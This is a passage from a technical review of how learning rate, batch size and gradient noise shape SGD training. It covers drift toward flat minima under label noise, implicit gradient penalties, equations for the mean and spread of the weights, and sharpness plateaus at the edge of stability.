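So far this only renames the balance of lengths. The analogy also gives a prediction about the entropy S, which measures how widely the weights are distributed:

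∂S/∂ln η − ∂S/∂ln λ = (d − 1)/2

Physicists call equations of this kind Maxwell relations. In simulations with three weights and artificial uniform noise, the loss, length and entropy matched the theory. Changing λ at a fixed η left the entropy constant, as the theory predicts for that loss.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each of many combinations of η and λ, with B = 128. They narrowed the network to 43,692 weights, so that it could not fit every image, and made it fully scale-invariant. With the measured σ² in the formula, the predicted length was close to the observed one except at large η and λ. The formula leaves out the full gradient, which also lengthens the weights, and including it removed most of the discrepancy.

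They estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 weight vectors saved during each run, and smoothed the estimates with a quadratic fit. The Maxwell relation then held to within 3 per cent. The largest error for the same architecture on CIFAR-100 was 5.6 per cent. For a four-layer convolutional network, the largest error was 17.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 23.3 per cent on CIFAR-100, where the entropy estimates were very noisy.

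But the Maxwell relation is weak evidence for the gas analogy, because it follows from the change of variable w = √η·v without any assumption about the noise. Raising η and lowering λ by the same factor leaves the distribution of v unchanged and stretches w by the square root of that factor, which adds (d − 1)/2 to the entropy for each unit of ln η. The agreement mainly shows that the runs had settled and that the entropy estimates were accurate enough.

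The uniform-noise assumption fails in several ways. The measured σ² changed with the settings, mainly with ηλ, so T is not proportional to √(ηλ). At λ = 0.1 it even fell as η rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rose again. Li, Lyu and Arora had found the noise at r = 1 roughly constant in their runs, so the square-root law is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the range of settings. Real gradient noise is also stronger in some directions than in others. The density then has the form exp(−Φ/T), where Φ is an unknown function that differs from the loss, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues could not test on networks whether SGD minimises the energy that their theory assigns to it.

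Ordinary networks also have some weights that are not scale-invariant, such as those in the last layer. In a ResNet-18 with 176,152 weights, only 1,600 were not scale-invariant, but σ² no longer depended on ηλ alone and the formula consistently underestimated the length.

### When the noise disappears

The balance requires gradients large enough to offset weight decay, but they become too small when a network fits every training example. Sadrtdinov and colleagues widened their ResNet-18 until it could fit every example, and held the effective rate η/r² fixed during training. At the three largest effective rates, the loss and the noise levelled off. At smaller rates, both were still falling after 10,000 steps, and the weights also began to shrink at about 100,000 steps.

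With a fixed learning rate η, shrinking weights raise the effective rate until training becomes unstable. The toy loss x²/(x² + y²) has curvature 2 at its minimum when the weight vector has length r = 1, so full-batch descent is stable there only while η/r² is below 1. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the values Li, Lyu and Arora used, weight decay shortens the weight vector by 5 per cent per step. A vector that starts near the minimum with length 1 therefore becomes too short for stable descent after about 22 steps. They found that runs from almost identical starting points then separated and became chaotic.

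Li, Lyu and Arora saw the same instability when they trained a 32-layer residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradients, η = 1.6 and λ = 0.0005. The network easily reached 100 per cent training accuracy but could not stay there, and the loss kept jumping from near zero to high values. A low learning rate only delays the point at which a normalised network with weight decay crosses the stability limit, whereas a linear regression model that fits every example comes to rest at any learning rate below its limit.

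## Two weights fitted to noisy labels

A network with more weights than it needs can make the same predictions at many different weight settings, so its minima can form a connected valley instead of a single point. SGD can then fluctuate across the valley and move along it. The smallest model with such a valley has two weights, u and v, and predicts their product for every example. If the target is 1, the pairs (1, 1), (4, 0.25) and (10, 0.1) all fit perfectly, and so does every other point on the curve uv = 1.

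Suppose that the labels carry fresh noise at every step, so that each label is 1 + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance σ². The loss on one example is ½(uv − 1 − ε)². Let r be the batch residual, which is uv − 1 minus the average noise in the batch. An SGD step is then

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − ηrvₜ and vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − ηruₜ

### How the two weights balance

Square both updates and subtract one from the other. The terms with a single factor of r cancel, because both equal −2ηruₜvₜ. The remainder is exact for any learning rate and any noise:

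uₜ₊₁² − vₜ₊₁² = (1 − η²r²)(uₜ² − vₜ²)

A residual r shrinks the imbalance u² − v² by the same amount whether r is positive or negative, so the effect of mean-zero noise accumulates. Near the valley r² averages about σ²/B, so the imbalance falls to 37 per cent of its value in about B/(η²σ²) steps.

The curvature changes along the way. On the curve uv = 1, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero along the valley and an eigenvalue of u² + v² across it, so Tr H = u² + v². This is about 16 at (4, 0.25) and reaches its lowest value, 2, at (1, 1). With η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, a run that starts at (4, 0.25) should pass through these stages:

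| Steps with B = 1 | Steps with B = 10 | u | v | Tr H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 16.1 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.2 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 300,000 | 1.21 | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 2.0 |

The training loss does not predict this movement, since all of these points fit the noiseless target equally well. The movement is also much slower than the fluctuations across the valley, whose relaxation time is 1/(η Tr H), or 6 steps at the start and 50 at the end.

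The number of steps needed to balance the weights depends on η²/B, so the ratio rule fails if we compare runs by steps. It holds if we compare them by examples, because the number of examples needed is B²/(η²σ²), which depends on η and B only through η/B. With η fixed, a batch ten times as large needs 100 times as many examples. Raising η tenfold as well brings the number back to 10,000 examples.

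This is true only for small steps. By the exact one-weight formula, the fluctuations of uv have variance η Tr H σ²/(B(2 − η Tr H)), and adding the label noise gives an average r² of

σ² / (B(1 − η Tr H/2))

At η = 0.01 this speeds up the first steps by 9 per cent, so the table slightly understates the speed. At η = 0.1 the product η Tr H starts at 1.6, and balancing is at first about five times as fast as the small-step estimate. At (1, 1) with B = 1, the rate becomes η²σ²/(1 − η). *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) derives the same expression for this model and points out that continuous-time analyses miss the factor 1/(1 − η).

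In their work on noise balance, Ziyin and colleagues derived the small-step law in the diffusion approximation. It applies whenever the loss on every example stays the same if one group of weights grows by some factor and another shrinks by it, as with the weights entering and leaving a ReLU unit. On the two-weight model, full-batch descent kept the imbalance u² − v² constant, and full-batch descent with Gaussian noise added to both weights wandered farther and farther along the valley. Only SGD brought the imbalance to zero. Its noise moves the weights in the direction (v, u), which is perpendicular to the valley, so the movement along the valley is a steady drift and not a random walk. SGD's stationary distribution lies entirely on the line u = v. Its variance along that line is ησ²/(2B) for small steps, and its variance perpendicular to the line is zero.

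With two whole layers, SGD balances the gradient noise between them but not necessarily their weights. Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units on noisy synthetic data. The norms of its two layers became roughly equal, while the noise terms in the researchers' law became exactly equal. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the result to a broader family of symmetries. For each symmetry, SGD has a single attracting point that does not depend on the starting weights, while the point reached by full-batch descent depends strongly on them.

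Very strong label noise instead shrinks both weights to zero, so the model learns nothing. Near (0, 0), each step multiplies two equal weights by 1 + η(1 + ε̄), where ε̄ is the average label noise in the batch. The average logarithm of this factor is about η − η²σ²/(2B), which is negative if ησ²/B exceeds 2, and the weights then shrink. Ziyin and colleagues describe this collapse as a phase transition, and it does not occur in a model with one weight.

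### Why fluctuations across a valley push along it

Two points at the same distance δ from the bottom of the valley, one on each side, both have an excess loss of ½hδ², where h is the curvature across the valley. Moving along the valley to a place with a smaller h lowers this excess, so the gradient step at both points has a component towards the flatter part. The components across the valley have opposite signs and cancel on average, but the components along it add up.

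To make this general, let m be the average of the weights over many runs and Σ their spread. Expanding the gradient around m to second order and averaging gives

∇L(m) + ½∇Tr(ΣH(m))

where the derivative acts on H and treats Σ as constant. The average iterate therefore descends the effective loss L + ½Tr(ΣH).

With label noise, Σ has a simple form. For a squared loss and a model that fits the noiseless labels, H is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples, where f is the model's prediction. As in linear regression, C is then σ²H and the small-step variance is ησ²/(2B) in every direction across the valley. Along the valley, the extra term therefore has the same slope as

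(ησ²/4B) · Tr H

The constant holds in the two-weight model, where the term is (ησ²/4B)(u² + v²). Gradient descent on this term shrinks each weight by a fraction η²σ²/(2B) per step, so both squares and the imbalance shrink by a fraction η²σ²/B, as in the identity for small steps. The loss only pulls the weights back to uv = 1. Label noise therefore acts on this model like weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.005 for η = 0.01, σ² = 1 and B = 1.

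### From two weights to general models

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved the first general result of this kind in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They showed that, for any smooth model with a squared loss and fresh label noise, a point with zero training error attracts SGD only if it is a local minimum, among all such points, of the average of ‖∇f‖² over the training examples. With the factor ½ in the loss, this average is Tr H.

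In one experiment, they recovered a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. They wrote the unknown matrix as UUᵀ, where U has 10,000 entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. For random measurements the penalty is proportional to the sum of squares of U, which equals the sum of the singular values of UUᵀ and tends to be small for matrices of low rank. Training error fell quickly to zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without label noise, but with it also fell to zero over a time proportional to 1/η².

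They also fitted two-layer ReLU networks to 12 points on a plane. Without label noise, five random starts gave five different curves through the points. With label noise, ten starts all gave simple curves, close to straight lines between neighbouring points. One run showed the drift along the valley clearly. Its loss was near zero long before the length of the fitted curve settled at about 4.3, compared with 5.2 without label noise. The effect vanished when they trained only one layer. The prediction is then linear in the trained weights, apart from units that switch on or off, so the curvature is the same all along the valley and SGD doesn't drift toward any particular part of it.

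The theorem of Blanc and colleagues is local and covers about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4. Ignoring constants, the theorem covers about 1,600 steps at η = 0.01, whereas a balancing time is 10,000 steps.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, removed this restriction and allowed large steps. They split each iterate into three parts: a noiseless descent on a regularised loss, a random fluctuation with mean zero, and a small error. Because the error stays small for a while, they could restart the argument from a new reference point again and again. If training starts near zero loss, SGD comes close to a stationary point of the regularised loss within a polynomial number of steps. The penalty is

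−(σ²/2B) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. For small steps it reduces to (ησ²/4B) Tr H. Its slope with respect to λᵢ is larger than the small-step value by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλᵢ/2), the same factor that speeds up balancing in the two-weight model. Large learning rates thus penalise the steepest directions disproportionately. For small steps, momentum strengthens the penalty by the same factor as it widens the spread.

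One test of the theory started from two ResNet-18 networks that already fitted the CIFAR-10 training set but did poorly on test images. The first came from full-batch training and had 76 per cent test accuracy. The second was trained on random labels and then on the true ones, and had 48 per cent. Training then continued with batches of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2, without augmentation or weight decay. The first network's accuracy rose to that of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second's came within one percentage point of it. Tr H fell as accuracy rose, and it fell faster at higher learning rates. Label noise moved both networks out of poor solutions, but the correlation between Tr H and accuracy doesn't settle whether flatness caused the improvement.

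A third approach takes the limit of small steps. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) speeds up time by a factor of 1/η², so that the slow drift stays visible as η goes to zero while the fluctuations across the valley become instantaneous. The path of SGD then converges to a path inside the valley. With label noise, this path is smooth and descends Tr H. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the weights instead follow a random walk along the valley, with a drift that lowers the logarithm of the curvature.

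Li and colleagues used this limit to study a linear model with d coefficients, each written as u² − v² with its own pair of weights. For a coefficient w, the sum u² + v² is smallest when one of the two weights is zero, where it equals |w|. Label noise therefore favours solutions with a small sum of |w|, which tend to have many zeros. If only κ coefficients are truly nonzero, SGD recovers them with about κ ln d examples from almost any starting point. Full-batch descent from large initial weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. With κ = 10 and d = 10,000, and ignoring constants, SGD needs about 92 examples and full-batch descent needs 10,000. The theorem requires a learning rate η below an unspecified threshold and a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

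A network with large initial weights starts in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In the rich regime, the features change. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) finds that label noise makes the second layer oscillate, that this gradually shrinks the weights, and that the network passes from the lazy to the rich regime. Extending the theory to nonlinear networks and classification is still an open problem.

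### Why the drift stops when the labels are clean

Without label noise, r = uv − 1, which shrinks to zero as the model learns. The factor 1 − η²r² then approaches 1, and the imbalance stops changing. For example, if training starts from u = 4 and v = 0.5 with η = 0.01, the residual starts at 1 and shrinks by about 16 per cent per step. The imbalance changes by only about 0.03 per cent before the model fits the target, and Tr H stays near 16 for the rest of training.

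The same thing happens in any model that interpolates its data, because the gradient noise and the spread are zero and the effective loss has no extra term. Damian and colleagues could use poor solutions as starting points because ordinary mini-batch SGD would have stayed at them. With the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, the noise never reaches zero, but it shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident.

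Few developers corrupt their labels on purpose, but ordinary training can produce similar gradient noise. Blanc and colleagues point out that SGD with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set in which every input appears twice, once with its label raised and once with its label lowered by the same amount. No model can fit both copies, so the gradient noise persists. It also persists with other data that have conflicting labels and, for a time, with data that a network is slow to fit.

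### Unequal noise and sharper minima

The preference for flat minima depends on C being proportional to H, and this proportionality fails if a model has several outputs and some labels are noisier than others. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a model of this kind exactly. In this model, SGD prefers the solution with the smallest gradient fluctuations, which is the flattest one only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. With unequal noise, SGD can converge to a solution of any sharpness. The paper reproduces the effect in fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers.

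*Learning the identity* (2026) gives figures for a network with two inputs, two outputs and two linear layers, whose product has to equal the identity matrix. The label noise has variance q in one output and 2 − q in the other. In the direction of the less noisy output, with variance q, the first layer shrinks to q^¼ and the second grows to q^(−¼). The large second-layer weights add little noise to the first layer's gradient there, because they multiply very little label noise, and the smaller first layer reduces the noise that the other output causes in the second layer's gradient.

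At q = 0.0001 the two values are 0.1 and 10. Tr H is then about 204, compared with 8 for the flattest solution, where both layers equal the identity. In experiments with ten runs per setting, the singular values settled near the predictions and came closer at the smaller of two learning rates. At q = 0 no finite solution minimises the gradient noise, so the second layer grows without bound.

For general noise, SGD may not minimise any fixed quantity. The drift is −½Tr(Σ∇H), and because Σ changes with position, the drift need not be the gradient of any function. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever.

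### A penalty on mini-batch gradients

Another account of implicit regularisation starts from the size of the steps and ignores the spread. If the weights followed the slope of the loss continuously for a time η, they would move by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, because the slope changes along the way. One discrete step moves them by −η∇L. The two agree to second order if the continuous path descends a modified loss instead:

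L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The gradient of the extra term is ½ηH∇L, which accounts for the difference. Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this penalty term for full-batch descent in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended it to mini-batches. They assumed that SGD uses every example once per epoch, and averaged the result of an epoch over all orders of the batches. The modified loss is then L plus η/4 times the average squared length of the mini-batch gradients. Averaged over random batches, it becomes

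L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + ((N − B)/(N − 1)) · (η/4B) · Tr C

The last term is new. For the two-weight model with noisy labels, Tr C = σ²(u² + v²), so for small batches this term is (ησ²/4B) Tr H, the same penalty as before.

The agreement is surprising, since Smith and colleagues leave the variance of the runs out of their analysis. When SGD draws batches independently, the noise builds up into a spread across the valley, and the spread causes the drift. When SGD passes through the data in shuffled order, the kicks within an epoch largely cancel, and for very small steps the spread is much narrower. The dependence between batches then causes the rest of the drift. The identity for u² − v² holds for any order of batches, so the weights balance at the same rate either way. The two accounts differ for other kinds of noise. If C is the same everywhere, the gradient penalty is constant and causes no drift,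 whereas independent kicks of equal strength in every direction push the weights towards lower curvature.

To test whether the penalty matters in practice, Smith and colleagues added it explicitly to the loss of a small wide residual network. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs, with a batch size of 32 and no batch normalisation. At a learning rate of 2⁻⁹, which is too small for the best accuracy, the penalty raised test accuracy substantially. The best penalty coefficient, 2⁻⁶, equalled the best learning rate without the penalty, as the theory predicts. Without the penalty, the learning rate with the best test accuracy was 16 times the one with the best training accuracy, but the two were equal when the penalty was added.

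Smith and colleagues also changed SGD so that it takes n small steps of size η/n on each batch before drawing the next. To first order, this version has the same diffusion approximation as ordinary SGD with learning rate η, but its penalty is only 1/n as large. With every other setting tuned in the same way, test accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent at n = 1 to 88.8 per cent at n = 16. They conclude that, at least for this network, the benefit of SGD comes from the finite size of its steps and not from the noise level η/B.

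In the two-weight model, each of n small steps multiplies the imbalance by 1 − (η/n)²r², so together they remove only 1/n as much as one large step. With 16 small steps per batch, the weights would balance 16 times more slowly at the same η/B. In the limit of infinitely many small steps, the weights follow each noisy batch continuously, which leaves u² − v² unchanged, so the drift disappears but the spread across the valley remains. The ordinary diffusion approximation ignores effects of order η² per step, which over 1/η² steps become as large as the drift itself.

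Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation neglects terms of third order in Nη/B, so it requires Nη/B to be small, but in their CIFAR-10 runs at the best learning rate it was about 24. For practical settings, the close match between the best penalty and the best learning rate is therefore better evidence than the derivation. Jonas Geiping's full-batch experiments also support this, since they needed an explicit penalty on gradient size to match SGD. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites those experiments as a case in which a bias of SGD can be made explicit, but also notes evidence that the noise makes no difference in some regimes.

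### Equations for the mean and the spread

So far Σ has been the stationary spread for a given position. During training, the position and the spread change together. Schmid and Murray start from the discrete update and derive a pair of coupled equations. Written as changes per step, they are

change in m = −η∇[L + ½Tr(ΣH)]

change in Σ = −η(ΣH + HΣ) + η²⟨HΣH⟩ + η²C/B

where ⟨ ⟩ is an average over batches. (Two further terms in the second equation couple the gradient noise to third derivatives of the loss.) In a valley the first term of the second equation narrows the spread. Where the curvature is negative, as near a saddle point, the same term widens it, because runs on either side of the saddle move apart. The HΣH term matters for large steps and produces the stability limit.

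The continuous version of these equations also has a small inertial term, because each step has finite length. When the spread is zero, eliminating this term gives Barrett and Dherin's penalty, (η/4)‖∇L‖². For independent batches, the equations therefore contain both accounts of implicit regularisation.

The derivation assumes that the weights have a nearly Gaussian distribution, which their mean and covariance describe fully. Schmid and Murray first tested this on a two-layer linear network with eight weights, training 800 copies from the same starting point with different random batches. The network learned two patterns of different strength one after the other, passing a saddle point each time. The equations predicted the average loss and the direction of the average update much better than noiseless descent did, especially with large steps and small batches. The penalty ½Tr(ΣH) peaked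 at each saddle, and in the noisiest settings its size came within a factor of ten of the loss.

The predicted peaks of the spread came at the right times but were too high. As the batch size fell, both this error and the third moment of the distribution, which is zero for a Gaussian, grew.

The next test used a network with 24 hidden units and 4,753 weights, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. From each of several starting points, reached partway through training, 256 copies ran for 200 steps. The equations predicted the average weights to within the sampling error of the 256 copies. Setting the spread to zero raised the error by about 4, 8 and 13 per cent at the three largest batch sizes, with the 13 per cent rise at the smallest of them, B = 256. So the spread measurably affects the path of the average, but the effect is small over 200 steps. At low and moderate noise,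 the predicted total variance was within 10 per cent of the measured variance, over a hundredfold range.

The prediction failed at smaller batch sizes. The distribution of losses across the copies developed heavy tails, like those that random multiplication produces in linear regression, and the error in the predicted variance grew as the tails got heavier. Some copies diverged at B = 32. With tails this heavy, even the variance measured from 256 copies is unreliable. The Gaussian assumption would also fail if the runs settled in several separate minima.

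These tests provide little evidence about the slow drift along a valley. The targets in the linear network had no label noise, so the gradient noise vanished at the end. Before comparing the spread with the simulations, Schmid and Murray also removed the part that lies along the valley, where rescaling the two layers leaves the loss unchanged. In the digit network, 200 steps are too few to show the drift. At its learning rate of 0.133 and B = 256, the two-weight model would take about 14,000 steps to balance even if the label noise had a variance of 1. The computation needed for the full covariance matrix grows quickly with the number of weights. The matrix has about 23 million entries for 4,753 weights, and nobody has checked the equations on a network with more than a few thousand weights.

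## Networks at the limit of stability

In a quadratic bowl the curvature is constant, so SGD becomes unstable only if the learning rate is set too high. Neural networks often reach the limit of stability even when the learning rate is small enough at first, because their sharpness rises during training until the learning rate is almost too large for it. The sharpness then stays near a level that depends on η and B, so the learning rate and batch size affect the spread both directly and through the curvature.

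### Full-batch training at 2/η

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues described this behaviour in 2021 for full-batch descent, which has no sampling noise. After a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rises steadily, which they called progressive sharpening. When it reaches 2/η, it stops rising and hovers there, usually slightly above, in a regime they called the edge of stability. With a squared loss, most of training takes place in this regime. In a quadratic bowl the weights would diverge, but the network's loss keeps falling over long stretches, though it fluctuates from step to step.

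In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a squared loss. At η = 0.01 the stability limit is 200, and the sharpness settled at 207.8. When they varied η between 0.005 and 0.02, the final sharpness changed roughly in proportion to 1/η, so the learning rate determines where the sharpening stops.

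In 2023 Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained why the weights do not diverge. Write S for the sharpness, u for the direction of greatest curvature, and y = S − 2/η for the excess over the limit. Let x be the displacement of the weights along u, measured from a path on which S equals 2/η. A step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so

x → −(1 + ηy)x

When y is positive, the weights jump back and forth across the valley in growing swings. With η = 0.01 and S = 204, each swing is 4 per cent larger than the last, so they double in size in about 18 steps.

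These swings push the weights towards lower curvature, as fluctuations across a valley do. On both sides of the valley the gradient contains an extra term ½x²∇S, so a step against the gradient lowers the sharpness. Two numbers describe the contest between this push and progressive sharpening:

- α = −∇L·∇S, the rate at which descending the loss raises the sharpness
- β = ‖∇S‖², the squared slope of the sharpness, leaving out its component along u

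Per step, the excess changes as

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

While x is small, the sharpness rises and passes 2/η. The swings then grow until x² exceeds 2α/β, when the sharpness starts to fall. Once it drops below 2/η, the swings shrink and the sharpness eventually rises again. Damian and his co-authors called this cycle self-stabilisation. Over many cycles x² must average 2α/β, or the sharpness would drift away from 2/η.

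They also proved, under assumptions about the higher derivatives of the loss, that full-batch descent stays close to a path that descends L while keeping S at or below 2/η. Each step on this path omits the component that would raise the sharpness but keeps the rest, so the loss continues to fall. The swings add ½Sx², or about x²/η, to the loss along the path.

Schmid and Murray obtain the same balance from their equations for the mean and the spread. In the full-batch case, the variance along u grows when S is above 2/η and shrinks when S is below it, while the effective loss L + ½Tr(ΣH) pushes the sharpness down in proportion to that variance. The only stationary point with nonzero variance has S = 2/η and variance 2α/β, apart from a small correction for the step size. In a single noiseless run, this variance is the squared size of the swings.

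### Lower plateaus with small batches

Cohen and colleagues noted that under SGD, sharpness instead stays below 2/η and does not settle at a value they could predict. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had already observed that sharpening ends earlier when the steps are larger or the batches smaller, but they did not say at what sharpness.

In the experiments of Liao and colleagues, one network reached a sharpness of 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000, and 190.8 with batches of 50. The difference was much larger for a small convolutional network, whose sharpness was 202 with the full batch and about 131 with batches of 50.

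Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) give the widest survey of these plateaus in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*. They trained a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, again with a squared loss, at several learning rates and many batch sizes. Reducing the batch size lowered the plateau in every setting. The plateau rose quickly with B for small batches, then flattened toward the full-batch value beyond a critical batch size that depended on η. A plot of the gap 2/η − S against B on logarithmic axes was not a straight line, so the gap did not follow a power law.

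The level at which the sharpness plateaus depends on the history of the run as well as on the current values of η and B. When the learning rate was cut partway through training, the sharpness rose again, but it stopped at a lower value than in a run that had used the smaller rate from the start.

### Batch sharpness

SGD never takes a step on the full loss. Each step follows the gradient g of one mini-batch, and the curvature that matters for overshooting is that of the mini-batch loss along g. Let H_B be the Hessian of the mini-batch loss. A step of −ηg changes the loss on its own batch by approximately

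−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀH_B g

The average change over batches is zero when

E[gᵀH_B g] / E‖g‖² = 2/η

Andreyev and Beneventano call the left-hand side batch sharpness. On average, a step lowers the loss on the batch that produced it when batch sharpness is below 2/η, and overshoots enough to raise that loss when it is above 2/η.

Batch sharpness can be well above the ordinary sharpness. For the two examples that share a minimum at 0 and have curvatures 1 and 3, the full loss has curvature 2. With B = 1 the gradient is θ or 3θ, so the batch sharpness is (1·1 + 3·9)/(1 + 9) = 2.8. The steeper example gets more weight because its gradient is larger.

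In the experiments of Andreyev and Beneventano, batch sharpness rose early in training and then levelled off at about 2/η for every batch size and learning rate, while the ordinary sharpness stopped at its lower plateau. They saw the same on 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers. Occasionally a run of batches with unusually high curvature made the weights overshoot. The loss jumped, and the batch sharpness spiked and then fell before sharpening resumed.

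A plateau alone does not prove that training is close to instability, so the experiments also included changes to η or B in the middle of a run. Raising η made the loss jump, after which batch sharpness settled at the new, lower value of 2/η and the ordinary sharpness fell with it. Reducing B also made the loss jump. A smaller batch does not immediately change the full loss or its sharpness, but it immediately raises batch sharpness because the curvature of small batches varies more. The ordinary sharpness was below 2/η before and after these changes, so a limit on the ordinary sharpness cannot explain the jumps. Lowering η or increasing B instead restarted the sharpening.

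These interventions are better evidence than the theorem that accompanies them. Andreyev and Beneventano state that, for quadratic losses, the mean squared mini-batch gradient grows exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a margin proportional to η. The two-curvature example is a counterexample. At η = 0.75, batch sharpness is 2.8 and 2/η is 2.67, but each step multiplies θ by either 0.25 or −1.25, so the mean squares of θ and of the gradient both shrink by 19 per cent per step. Multiplying both curvatures by a large number and dividing η by the same number leaves these multipliers unchanged and makes the margin as small as one likes. In this example batch sharpness reaches 2/η at η = 0.71, while the mean-square stability limit is η = 0.8.

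Later work also changed the definition of batch sharpness. Liao and colleagues, and *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), average the ratio gᵀH_B g/‖g‖² over batches instead of dividing one average by another. With a single weight, this equals the ordinary sharpness, which is 2 in the example and reaches 2/η only at η = 1. The new definition therefore signals instability too late in this example, while the earlier one signals it too early. The two may be closer in networks with many weights, but the measurements of Liao and colleagues do not clearly confirm a plateau at 2/η. At B = 100 they found a batch sharpness of about 183, when 2/η was 200 and the ordinary sharpness was also about 200. Batch sharpness is best treated as an empirical indicator that works well in the networks where researchers have tried it.

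### Noise-driven and curvature-driven oscillation

Andreyev and Beneventano call the ordinary spread, which occurs even in a flat bowl, noise-driven oscillation. They distinguish it from curvature-driven oscillation, in which the steps overshoot a valley too narrow for the learning rate. The distinction matters because a ratio very similar to batch sharpness equals 2/η in both cases.

The ratio restates the relation that Yaida obtained from a loss that is constant on average. With H the Hessian of the full loss, a step changes that loss on average by approximately

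−η‖∇L‖² + ½η²E[gᵀHg]

Setting this to zero gives

E[gᵀHg] / ‖∇L‖² = 2/η

where both the top and the bottom are averages over the positions that the weights visit. Andreyev and Beneventano derive it from the stationary covariance instead, for small steps.

The curvature does not appear on the right-hand side. In the one-weight bowl the ratio works out as

h + σ²/(BhΣ)

and the exact spread makes the last term equal to 2/η − h, whatever h is. With h = 1 and η = 0.1 the ratio is 20, although the curvature is 1 and the bowl is stable up to η = 2. The ratio thus shows that the weights have spread out until the noise cancels the descent. It does not show how close they are to instability. If the loss is still falling by an average of Δ per step, the ratio is lower by a factor of 1 − Δ/(η‖∇L‖²), so it also comes close to 2/η when the noise undoes most of the progress that the gradient would otherwise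 make.

Unlike this ratio, batch sharpness uses the curvature of each batch in the numerator and divides by the mean squared length of the mini-batch gradient, which includes the noise. In the one-weight bowl every batch has curvature h, so batch sharpness stays at h = 1.

Andreyev and Beneventano illustrate the difference with a simulation of a single weight and Gaussian data. They raised the learning rate η in stages. Each time, the oscillations widened and settled again, and the ratio stayed at 2/η. The loss diverged only when η passed 2.

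Networks behave in the same way before they reach the limit. Sungyoon Lee and Cheongjae Jang reported in 2023 that the ratio with the full Hessian stays near 2/η throughout training. In Andreyev and Beneventano's runs, it reached that value while the network was still sharpening. Doubling the learning rate at that point, with batch sharpness below half of 2/η, did not make the loss jump, but doubling it after batch sharpness had passed half of 2/η did. Cutting the batch size also made the loss jump only at the later point.

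Lee and Jang also help explain why the full-batch sharpness sits slightly above 2/η. Full-batch descent holds the curvature along the gradient, ∇LᵀH∇L/‖∇L‖², at 2/η. This curvature is smaller than the largest eigenvalue unless the gradient points exactly along u. The level shifts further because the curvature depends on position.

### Gradient noise and the gap below 2/η

Liao and colleagues extend self-stabilisation to SGD by adding gradient noise along u. Let σᵤ² be the variance of the mini-batch gradient in that direction, which is uᵀCu/B. If ζ is the noise itself, a step gives

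x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

while the average change in y is the same as before. For the sharpness to stay constant on average, x² must still average 2α/β. For the average of x² to stay constant, it must satisfy

E[x²] = (1 + ηy)² E[x²] + η²σᵤ²

The noise adds variance at every step, so the factor (1 + ηy)² has to be below 1, which requires a negative y. For small y the solution is

y = −ησᵤ²/(2E[x²]) = −ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

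The sharpness therefore settles ηβσᵤ²/(4α) below 2/η. This gap grows with the noise. It also grows with β, because a stronger push keeps the swings smaller. It shrinks as α grows, because larger swings are needed to offset faster sharpening.

This is the exact one-weight formula for the spread, solved for the curvature. In a bowl, the known curvature determines the spread. Here the sharpening sets the spread along u to 2α/β, and the sharpness moves to the value that produces it. Suppose η = 0.01, σᵤ² = 0.2 and 2α/β = 0.0001. The gap is then 10, and the sharpness settles near 190. Halving the batch doubles σᵤ² and lowers the sharpness to about 180, but the spread along u stays at 0.0001.

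The derivation treats α, β and the Hessian as constant over the period in question, assumes that x² and y are nearly uncorrelated, and requires the noise to be small. Liao and colleagues checked the correlation assumption in a separate simulation and found the error small. They also simulated the two equations with η = 0.01 and 2α/β = 0.5. As they raised the noise variance from 0 to 40, the average of x² stayed at 0.5 and the average sharpness fell, as the formula predicts.

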